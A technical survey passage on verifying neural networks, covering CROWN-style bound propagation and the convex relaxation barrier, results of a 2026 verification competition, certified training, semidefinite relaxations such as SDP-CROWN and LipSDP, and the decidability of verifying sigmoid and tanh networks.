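Bound propagation with branch and bound suits graphics processors. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplications by the network's weight matrices, which training also uses, and standard deep learning software can compute the gradients for the slopes and multipliers. Shi and colleagues' program bounds many branches at once and adjusts the number to fill the processor's memory. A simplex solver, by contrast, takes a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

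### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can improve CROWN's bounds only up to a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* for CROWN and all other methods that enclose each neuron separately in a convex set. No such method can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every ReLU, with the tightest neuron ranges that such programs can provide.

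The toy network's bound is already at the barrier. At $x = (1, 0)$ both ReLUs have input 1 and output 1, but the triangle allows each output to be as large as 1.5, so their sum can reach 3. Changing the lower slopes has no effect because this bound depends only on the upper lines, and any convex set that contains the ReLU's graph must also contain those lines.

How much the barrier matters in practice depends on how close existing methods already were to it. In experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10), some trained normally and others trained for robustness. For each network, they compared the radius that the linear programs could certify with the radius at which an attack found a misclassified image. The exact solutions did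 little to close the gap left by relaxations that take less computation, so optimizing the same relaxation faster or more accurately would not have been enough.

One way past the barrier is to relax several neurons jointly. In the toy network, the two ReLU inputs cannot both be 2, since their sum is $2x_1$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the outputs, this connection justifies the constraint

$$y_1 + y_2 \le \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + 1.$$

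Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same expression with 2 in place of 1. The joint constraint lowers the bound from 3 to $x_1 + 1 \le 2$, the exact maximum, without splitting. But a network with thousands of unstable neurons has an enormous number of possible groups, and finding the tightest constraints for a group takes much more computation as the group grows.

Branching instead avoids the limit by splitting ReLUs into their active and inactive cases. Each case is linear, so a split ReLU no longer needs the triangle relaxation, and the ranges of later neurons often shrink too. Each branch still has its own convex barrier, but these barriers approach the true answer as splitting continues.

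### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN has won the yearly competition every time from 2023 to 2026. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks, and NeuralSAT and PyRAT came second and third. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, chosen because at least half of the participants voted for them. The tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem.

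The organizers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so the maximum total is 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report that in the regular track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, Vibecheck 2,278.6, PyRAT 1,813.6, NeuralSAT 1,725.5 and NNV 1,149.5. The top three also led the smaller extended track. Vibecheck, the tool built with Claude Code, combines many of the techniques above with mixed-integer programming and its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

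The 2026 rules also require a counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed input set. In earlier years it could lie slightly outside, so one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, with both answers counting as correct. If a counterexample's output falls short of violating the property by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that found it still earns points, but the counterexample cannot invalidate another tool's proof.

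Ladner and colleagues report results for individual benchmarks, which lets readers compare pure ReLU networks with networks that have other operations. The table counts the problems each tool solved, whether by proof or by counterexample.

| Benchmark | Nonlinear operations | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | ReLU | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
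| TinyImageNet image classifier | ReLU | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| Stability of a drone controller | ReLU | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Image classifiers under distribution shift | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Networks for computer systems | ReLU, sigmoid | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 |
| Power grid control | ReLU, sigmoid, squares, sine, cosine | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | softmax, products | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |

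The best tools handled benchmarks with sigmoids and trigonometric functions, but these benchmarks are easier than the image classifiers in other ways. The power grid networks have at most 402 inputs, and their predictions come from a plain ReLU network. The other functions appear only in a second part that computes how far a prediction violates the physical constraints.

The vision transformers were much harder to verify for their size. They have at most 76,000 parameters, about one-fiftieth as many as the TinyImageNet classifier. Their benchmark omits images with easily found counterexamples, so a fair comparison should leave out counterexamples in the other two benchmarks as well. With those excluded, α,β-CROWN proved 76% of the remaining CIFAR-100 problems, 86% of the TinyImageNet problems and 62% of the transformer problems. All three benchmarks exclude images that plain linear bounds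 could already certify. The comparison does not isolate the effect of softmax, because the networks also differ in training and structure.

The table omits ACT, which finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, in about a second each. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points, and α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark fell to 61.5. ACT's proofs are weak evidence that vision transformers are now easy to verify, because the designers' filtering makes the benchmark poor at exposing false proofs, as the designers themselves warn. Brix and colleagues report that the 2024 version of the verifier Marabou was unsound on this benchmark because the optimizer it used could declare a problem infeasible when a counterexample was expected.

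The results for SuperSimple, the entrant that used linear bounds without splitting, suggest roughly how much branching helps. SuperSimple proved 120 properties on malware classifiers, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, but none on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The CIFAR-100 difference exaggerates how much branching helps on a typical image, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the filtering had already removed many easy images.

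### Why a 138-million-parameter network was verifiable

One benchmark uses VGG16, a ReLU image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all of the benchmark's 18 properties. These cover changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so the result may not mean that verification now works in general for networks of this size.

A change to one pixel affects very few neurons in the first layer. VGG16's first layer applies 64 filters at each of the image's 50,176 positions, which gives about 3.2 million ReLUs. Each filter covers a 3-by-3 patch, so one pixel can influence at most 576 of them. The rest have fixed outputs that the verifier can calculate. The change spreads in later layers, but the neurons' ranges can stay narrow enough that few of them become unstable. The ranges can also stay this narrow when every pixel varies by a sufficiently small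 amount.

α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 27 seconds for each of 15 properties and more than 1,000 seconds for each of the other three. Vibecheck proved one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved none. As with the aircraft networks, the number of unstable neurons predicts difficulty better than the number of parameters. These 18 properties are also weak evidence of how often the network is robust, because at a radius where most images have counterexamples, no verifier could certify those images.

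### Training networks for certification

A network is easier to certify if its training takes the verifier's bounds into account. Gowal and colleagues do this with interval bound propagation. For each training image, interval arithmetic bounds every class score over all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a chosen radius. The training program then combines the correct class's lower bound with every other class's upper bound and applies the usual classification loss to this worst case. Reducing the loss raises the correct class's lower bound relative to the other classes' upper bounds, until the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case.

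Interval bounds are loose, so the method penalizes many weights that would cause no real misclassification, and ordinary accuracy suffers. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), mixes the interval loss with the loss on an adversarial image, meaning an image from the box that an attack has chosen to cause an error:

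$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

The attack may miss the worst image, so its loss is at most the true worst-case loss. The interval loss is at least the true worst-case loss. A small weight $w$ keeps more ordinary accuracy, but interval bounds alone cannot certify the resulting network, so certification also requires branch and bound.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks this way for a 2026 benchmark and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

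| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

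Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so training for robustness at radius 8/255 lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Even with this loss, the verifier can certify only about a third of the images.

Some of the shortfall comes from the verifier. At radius 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but if every image that timed out were robust, its accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. Across the six networks, 2,994 images timed out at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems drawn from these networks, which were deliberately chosen to include many hard ones.

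In principle, a ReLU network can be both accurate and certifiable with interval bounds. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function as closely as desired and whose interval bounds on every box come as close as desired to the function's true range there. Their theorem does not provide a practical way to train such a network.

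Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a limit in the other direction in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. A small example shows how both theorems can hold. Take the points $-2$, 0 and 2 on a line, where the middle point belongs to one class and the outer two to another, and let the sign of

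$$f(x) = 1 - s - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - s), \qquad 0 \le s < 1,$$

decide the class. This function is positive exactly when $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so the classification is robust for every radius below 1. Around the middle point, though, interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs reach their maximum at once, as if $x$ were at both ends of its range. It can therefore certify only radii below $(1 + s)/2$. With $s = 0$ the limit is 0.5, and with $s = 0.8$ it is 0.9. For any radius below 1 we can choose an $s$ that works, but whichever $s$ we choose, some slightly larger radius remains true and unprovable.

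## Semidefinite relaxations: treating ReLU as a quadratic constraint

Relaxations that enclose each neuron separately cannot get past the convex barrier, however well a verifier optimizes them. Semidefinite relaxations (SDP) can, because they keep track of products between neurons. They start from a description of ReLU without cases or binary variables. If $z$ is a neuron's input and $a$ its output, then $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when

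$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a(a - z) = 0.$$

The equation forces $a$ to equal 0 or $z$, and the inequalities ensure that it equals the larger of the two. The range $l \le x \le u$ is also equivalent to a quadratic constraint, $(x - l)(x - u) \le 0$. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, used these constraints to write the verification of a ReLU network as a quadratic program, an optimization problem whose terms multiply at most two variables. This program is exactly equivalent to the original problem, so it is just as hard to solve.

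### Lifting the products into a matrix

The relaxation first collects the number 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs into a vector $v$ and forms the matrix $P = vv^\top$, which contains every product of two entries of $v$. The equation $a^2 = az$ is quadratic in the original variables but linear in the entries of $P$, and every other constraint is also linear in those entries. The only difficult requirement left is that $P$ equals $vv^\top$ for some $v$ whose first entry is 1. This holds exactly when the top-left entry of $P$ is 1, $P$ has no negative eigenvalues (it is "positive semidefinite"), and $P$ has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row.

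The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the other two. For a single variable $x$, with $X$ standing for its square, this loosens $X = x^2$ to $X \ge x^2$. The resulting convex problem is called the Shor relaxation. Its maximum is a sound upper bound, because dropping a condition can only add candidates.

Every positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its corner contains the average products of pairs of entries in some random vector. The relaxation therefore adds candidates in which the network's values are random, and it requires the constraints to hold only on average.

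For a single neuron, the SDP relaxation can be looser than the triangle. If the input ranges from $-1$ to 3 and averages 0, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.75, but the SDP allows $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.87$. Later SDP verifiers add the triangle's upper line as an extra constraint. The SDP has an advantage when there are several neurons.

### The toy network

Raghunathan and colleagues compare the two relaxations on the toy network used above, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two outputs, the quadratic equalities are

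$$a_1^2 = a_1(x_1 + x_2), \qquad a_2^2 = a_2(x_1 - x_2).$$

Write $s = a_1 + a_2$ for the network's output and $d = a_1 - a_2$. Adding the equalities and multiplying by 2 gives $s^2 + d^2 = 2x_1 s + 2x_2 d$, and completing the squares gives

$$(s - x_1)^2 + (d - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 2.$$

So $s - x_1$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$, and $s \le 1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.414$. Every step also holds for averages, because the average of a square is never negative and never less than the square of the average. The SDP bound is therefore at most about 2.414, compared with 3 for the triangle relaxation and a true maximum of 2.

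The bound cannot be lower than 2.414 either. Fix $x_1 = 1$ and let a coin flip decide whether $x_2$ is 1 or $-1$:

| $x_2$ | $z_1$ | $a_1$ | $a_1(a_1 - z_1)$ | $z_2$ | $a_2$ | $a_2(a_2 - z_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.707 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.707 | −0.5 |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, both neurons violate the ReLU equation and the output is 2.414, but the violations cancel when averaged over the two outcomes.

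The SDP's advantage over linear programming can grow with the number of neurons. For one hidden layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs and random weights of $\pm 1$, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear program's bound on the sum of the outputs is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{m}$. If $m = d$, the ratio of the linear program's bound to the SDP's grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

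Extra constraints tighten the relaxation. Multiplying $a_1 \ge z_1$ by $1 + x_2 \ge 0$ gives $(a_1 - z_1)(1 + x_2) \ge 0$. This holds for the real network, but the left side averages $-0.29$ in the coin flip. Adding the constraint lowers the bound below 2.414. The moment hierarchy, whose first level is the Shor relaxation, adds such constraints systematically. Level $k$ uses a matrix with one row for every product of up to $k$ variables. The dual sum-of-squares hierarchy proves the same kind of bound by writing the gap between bound and output as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. For bounded problems, the bounds converge to the exact maximum as $k$ grows, but the matrices quickly become too large to handle. An aircraft controller with 5 inputs and 300 neurons needs 306 rows at level one, 46,971 at level two and about 4.8 million at level three.

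### How far off can the bound be?

For some quadratic problems, there is a proven limit on how loose the Shor relaxation can be. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) cites two such guarantees. By the S-lemma, the relaxation is exact for maximizing a quadratic function over a single Euclidean ball. For maximizing a bilinear form $\sum_{ij} A_{ij} x_i y_j$ with every $x_i$ and $y_j$ between $-1$ and 1, the relaxation's bound is at most the Grothendieck constant, which lies between 1.67 and 1.79, times the true maximum. For example, the maximum of $x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 - x_2y_2$ on this box is 2, and the SDP bound is $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$.

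Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer showed in 2009 that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, improving on that factor for all bilinear forms is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that OpenAI has released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. With the conjecture proved, no polynomial-time algorithm, including any fixed level of the moment hierarchy, can beat the factor for all bilinear forms unless P = NP. This limit is worst-case, so a particular weight matrix may allow a much better bound.

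Neither guarantee covers a ReLU network, where each neuron contributes its own quadratic equation. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied when the relaxation is still exact. The problem is to find the smallest input change that brings the network's output within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target. For one hidden layer, the relaxation is exact under certain conditions on the target and the weights. But even for a single neuron, with a starting input of $-1$ and a target output of $1$, it is loose whenever $\tfrac{1}{2} \le \rho < 1$. With several hidden layers, it is usually loose.

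Zhang explains this geometrically by treating the entries of $P$ as inner products of vectors. The relaxation is exact when all the vectors lie on one line, which corresponds to random values with no spread. In a deep network, one layer's outputs can already have some spread when they enter the next.

### Certifying networks that nobody trained for it

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three fully connected digit classifiers, with a perturbation radius of 0.1 and 1,000 test images. None of the networks had been trained for verification with this SDP. The attack column gives the share of images that withstood an attack, an upper limit on the share any verifier could certify.

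| Network | Withstood attack | Certified by SDP | Certified by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained with a bound on its gradient | 85% | 80% | 3% |
| One hidden layer, trained with a linear-programming bound | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| Three hidden layers, trained on adversarial images | 91% | 82% | 0% |

The linear program did well only on the network trained for it. For a typical image, about 20% of that network's hidden neurons were unstable, compared with 75% in the network trained with the gradient bound. Even on the network trained for the linear program, the SDP did slightly better. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, while the linear program took five minutes.

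Those 25 minutes were for networks with at most 500 hidden neurons. For a network with $n$ neurons, standard interior-point solvers take time on the order of $n^6$ and memory on the order of $n^4$, according to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020). A network with 10,000 neurons would need roughly 10 petabytes of memory.

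Their own solver never stores the matrix. It gives each constraint a nonnegative multiplier and adds the weighted constraints to the objective, which produces a quadratic function that is at least as large as the original objective at every allowed point. If all $N$ inputs and neuron outputs are rescaled to lie between $-1$ and 1, this function has the form $c + \tfrac12 v^\top M v$, where $v$ again starts with a 1. No entry of $v$ exceeds 1 in size, so the squared length of $v$ is at most $N + 1$ and the function is at most

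$$c + \frac{N+1}{2}\,\max\bigl(\lambda_{\max}(M),\, 0\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(M)$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. This is the bound in its simplest form. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so the solver can improve them by gradient steps and stop at any time. To estimate the eigenvalue it only needs to multiply $M$ by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Memory therefore grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. For the final certificate, the solver replaces the estimate with a full eigenvalue computation, which takes about five minutes on a large convolutional network.

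Dathathri and colleagues applied it to 500 test images per network. These convolutional networks were trained for robustness but not for verification:

| Network | Radius | Withstood attack | Certified by SDP | Certified by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 10,000 neurons | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 neurons | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 neurons | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

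Verifying one image could take up to three hours on a graphics processor. The larger CIFAR-10 network withstood more attacks than the smaller one, yet the solver certified fewer of its images. Dathathri and colleagues saw this gap between resisting attacks and being certified widen in preliminary tests on bigger networks, so memory was no longer the only obstacle. The linear programs in this comparison also did not use branching, which today's leading tools rely on.

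### Depth, classes and Euclidean distance

Interior-point solvers can also fail when the matrix is small, because they need the problem to have a solution strictly inside the allowed set, with every eigenvalue of $P$ above zero. A neuron that always outputs zero makes this impossible because it puts a zero on the diagonal of $P$, and finding and removing all such neurons beforehand would take too much computation. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested digit classifiers with only 20 neurons per layer. Two established SDP formulations solved 98% and 82% of the problems at eight layers, 14% and 2% at ten, and none at twelve.

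Removing the bounds on intermediate neurons let the solver finish every problem on networks of up to twelve layers and 66% of those with sixteen layers. Ueda and colleagues conclude that these bounds do more harm than good, since the quadratic encoding of ReLU works without them. But Raghunathan and colleagues had already tried leaving the bounds out of their own SDP, which then failed to certify over 90% of the images. Ueda and colleagues measured the loss of tightness only on problems that all the methods could solve, which excludes most of the deep networks. Removing the bounds may therefore help the solver finish without helping it certify much on wider networks.

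The number of classes is also a problem, because earlier methods solved a separate SDP for each wrong class. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, handle all the wrong classes in a single SDP. They add a variable for each wrong class, require exactly one of these variables to equal 1, and multiply each by its class's score, which a quadratic program allows. They also remove stable neurons, which shrinks the matrix.

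On a fully connected CIFAR-100 classifier with a radius of 0.001, their method averaged 35 minutes per image, whereas the class-by-class version took nearly 26 hours on the one image they tried. The network was a poor classifier, labeling only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the method certified 121 of those. On a nine-layer digit classifier with 200 neurons per layer, the method certified 71 of 100 images, compared with 56 for the class-by-class version. With 100 neurons per layer, it certified 25 of 96 images, fewer than the class-by-class version's 41.

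A hybrid approach handles the largest networks, for perturbations limited in Euclidean distance. The squared changes to all the pixels may sum to at most $\rho^2$, so the allowed inputs form a ball. Ordinary bound propagation chooses its lines for the box around the ball, and in $n$ dimensions the box's corners are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, derive better lines from an SDP and insert them into bound propagation, with one extra parameter per layer. Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$,

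$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{|x_1| + |x_2|}{2}.$$

The last term can reach 1 on the box but is at most $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$ on the unit disc, and SDP-CROWN uses this smaller constant.

Chiu and colleagues used the hybrid method SDP-CROWN to certify 63.5% of 200 test images for a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, taking 73 seconds per image. The best bound-propagation tool certified 6%, even with branching and cutting planes, and an attack showed that at most 72.5% could be certified. SDP-CROWN is looser than a full SDP. On a small digit classifier, a full SDP certified 53% of images at 0.3 hours each, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in a few seconds.

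They had also retrained all these networks to have small Lipschitz constants. Without such training, a weight matrix can turn the ball into a long, tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an axis-aligned ellipsoid that can be far wider in some directions. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that keeps the tilted shape. To avoid a large semidefinite constraint, it uses a stricter test that is easy to compute, which compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the sizes of the other entries in its row.

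On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with $\rho = 32/255$, the new version certified 39.5% of images, compared with 9% for the original. Branch and bound raised the 39.5% to 49%, against an upper limit of 63.5%. According to the same paper, full SDP solvers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

### Using only the slope of the activation

The quadratic approach also works for activations that have no straight pieces. Take any activation whose slope always lies between 0 and 1, and compare two of its inputs. If they differ by $\Delta z$, the outputs differ by some $\Delta a$ between 0 and $\Delta z$, so

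$$\Delta a\,(\Delta a - \Delta z) \le 0.$$

This constraint has the form of the ReLU equation, with differences in place of values and an inequality in place of the equality. Both ReLU and tanh satisfy it. LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines such constraints in an SDP to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. If the constant for a score margin is $L$ and the margin at some image exceeds $L\rho$, the answer cannot change within Euclidean distance $\rho$ of that image.

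For the toy network, the earlier algebra carries over directly:

$$(\Delta s - \Delta x_1)^2 + (\Delta d - \Delta x_2)^2 \le \Delta x_1^2 + \Delta x_2^2.$$

So $\Delta s$ is at most $\Delta x_1$ plus the length of the input change, and therefore at most twice that length. The bound $L = 2$ is exact for both ReLU and tanh, because the output can change at that rate where both neurons have slope 1.

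Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers also gives 2 here. LipSDP can give a smaller bound than this product, but Chiu and colleagues found little difference in their 2025 comparison. On a small convolutional digit classifier, the product certified 77.5% of images after 0.1 seconds, and LipSDP certified 78.5% after 0.9 hours. SDP-CROWN certified 81.5%. The networks' training had kept the product small, which favors the product method. LipSDP computes its constant only once per network, but that constant must cover every pair of inputs, so LipSDP cannot benefit when most neurons are stable near a particular image, or when a tanh neuron is on a flat part of its curve there.

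## Sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU networks

LipSDP's slope constraint holds for both ReLU and tanh, but of the two, only ReLU can be split into linear cases for exact verification. For curved activations such as tanh, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always give an exact answer.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, comparison and phrases such as "for all" and "there exists". In the same 1951 work, he asked whether an algorithm could still do this if the statements also contained the exponential function.

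Such an algorithm would verify sigmoid networks exactly. The equation $y = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, is equivalent to $(e^z + 1)\,y = e^z$, so we can rewrite the network and its specification as one statement about exponentials. The same rewriting works for tanh.

Isac and colleagues proved the converse as well, but only for networks that may also use a rarer activation, NLReLU, defined as $\tau(x) = \ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1)$. Their proof builds a logarithm out of activations. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

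$$\sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \tau(x) = \ln x,$$

because the three terms are $\ln x - \ln(1-x)$, then $-\ln(1+x) + \ln(1-x)$, then $\ln(1+x)$. A verification problem can express an inverse by giving the network an extra input $a$ and requiring that $\sigma(a) = x$. With logarithms, it can also express multiplication, since $ab = c$ for positive numbers exactly when $\ln a + \ln b = \ln c$. The search for a counterexample can then encode any system of equations in polynomials and the function $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that an algorithm for such systems would solve Tarski's whole problem.

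Isac and colleagues could not remove NLReLU from this half of the proof. Networks with only sigmoid or tanh might therefore be exactly verifiable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no.

The best evidence that such an algorithm exists is Schanuel's conjecture. It concerns $n$ real numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others, together with their $n$ exponentials. It states that at least $n$ of these $2n$ numbers are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Applied to 1 and $e$, whose exponentials are $e$ and $e^e$, the conjecture implies that $e$ and $e^e$ are algebraically independent. An algorithm needs such facts to recognize when an expression is exactly zero, because computing more digits can only show that a number differs from zero.

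Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the real form of the conjecture implies a positive answer to Tarski's question, and that a positive answer is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, give a new proof of the first result. They show that if the conjecture is true, a short list of axioms settles every statement about real exponentiation. An algorithm can then decide any such statement by listing proofs from the axioms until it finds one of the statement or its negation, though this might take extremely long.

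Neither problem appears to have been solved by November 2026. That month, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture for the main theorem of *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, and Bournez and colleagues still described the exact problem for smooth activations as depending on contested hypotheses.

Tarski's problem does not cover sine. Statements that combine the exponential function, sine and the constants $\pi$ and $\log 2$ are undecidable, but the usual argument uses sine's infinitely many zeros to pick out the whole numbers. A network with bounded inputs reaches only finitely many of those zeros, so the argument does not apply to it. GELU involves the integral of the bell curve, so a solution to Tarski's problem would not automatically settle whether GELU networks can be verified either.

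### One hidden layer, and answers with a tolerance

With a single hidden layer of sigmoids, exact verification is possible whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, proved this for inputs that range over intervals and properties that restrict only the outputs. Suppose a neuron's weights are ½ and −⅓. With $t_j = e^{-y_j/6}$ for each input $y_j$, the exponential in its sigmoid becomes

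$$e^{-(y_1/2 - y_2/3)} = \frac{t_1^3}{t_2^2}.$$

The same substitution removes every exponential of an input, leaving polynomials that Tarski's original algorithm can handle. The substitution fails for a second hidden layer, where exponentials appear inside other exponents, as in $e^e$.

The published theorem requires the exponentials of the biases and of the rescaled interval ends to be rational. This rules out ordinary decimal biases and intervals, because $e$ raised to a nonzero rational power is never rational, although Ivanov and colleagues call their assumptions mild. But the requirement is unnecessary. If the biases and interval ends are rational, all these constants are powers of one number, $e^{1/D}$ for some whole number $D$. A polynomial with rational coefficients is zero at this number only if all its coefficients are zero. Otherwise, computing enough digits gives its sign, which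 is all that Tarski's algorithm requires.

For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues accept answers that are correct up to a tolerance $\delta$ on every constraint. They use the fact that the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation $\sigma' = \sigma(1 - \sigma)$. For a neuron with input $z$, the function $y(t) = \sigma(tz)$ starts at ½ at time 0, changes at the rate $z\,y(1-y)$, and reaches $\sigma(z)$ at time 1. A layer of sigmoids therefore becomes a set of differential equations solved over one unit of time, and a network becomes a sequence of such sets.

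This translation lets existing tools for physical systems analyze a controller together with the machine it controls. Ivanov and colleagues proved that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill, and that another flies a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. They also compared Verisig's running time with that of a mixed-integer program that approximated each sigmoid with line segments. The mixed-integer program was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

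### Why undecidability would matter little in practice

If the exact problem were undecidable, no verifier could be both sound and complete, but sound verifiers would work as well as they do now. Suppose a verifier has to prove that $h(x) > 0$ on a box. If the minimum of $h$ is positive, it can cut the box into pieces small enough that interval arithmetic proves the property on each one. If the minimum is negative, the counterexamples fill a small region, and a fine enough grid of test points will hit it. A verifier that keeps refining both the pieces and the grid can run forever only when the minimum is exactly zero.

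A trained network is unlikely to produce an exact tie, and rounding errors would make one meaningless. Near-ties and large numbers of inputs are bigger problems, because the verifier may have to split the problem into far more pieces than it has time to examine. The bounds must therefore be tight before splitting begins.

### Tangents and chords

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions that curve upward to the left of zero and downward to the right. On a range $[l, u]$ to the right of zero, the chord joining the ends of the curve lies below the curve, and every tangent lies above it. To the left of zero, these positions are reversed.

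If the range contains zero, the chord may cross the curve. In that case, the verifier finds the tangent that passes through the left end of the curve and touches it somewhere on the right. This tangent is a valid upper line, as is any tangent that touches the curve further right. The lower lines follow by symmetry.

In the toy network $g(x) = \tanh(x_1 + x_2) + \tanh(x_1 - x_2)$ on $[-1, 1]^2$, both neurons have inputs between −2 and 2. The tangent through the left end touches the curve at about 0.77 and is roughly $0.582z + 0.199$. Adding the lines for the two neurons cancels $x_2$ and gives $g(x) \le 1.163x_1 + 0.398$, which is at most 1.56. Interval arithmetic gave 1.928. If the verifier instead uses the tangent at 1, which is about $0.420z + 0.342$, the bound falls to

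$$2\tanh(1) \approx 1.523.$$

This is the exact maximum, and $g$ reaches it at $x = (1, 0)$, the middle of an edge of the box. At the corner $(1, 1)$, the output is 0.964, so checking only the corners would have missed the maximum.

No splitting was necessary, whereas the ReLU version needed three cases to get from 3 down to 2. But smoothness alone does not explain the difference, as the same calculation for four activations shows:

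| Activation | True maximum of $g$ | Best bound from one line per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 3 |
| GELU | 1.954 | 2.909 |
| tanh | 1.523 | 1.523 |
| sine | 1.683 | 1.683 |

GELU is smooth, but it has nearly the same shape as ReLU. Its best linear upper bound on this range is the chord, which lies far above the curve in the middle. Tanh and sine curve downward where $g$ is largest, so their upper bound can be a tangent line that touches the curve there.

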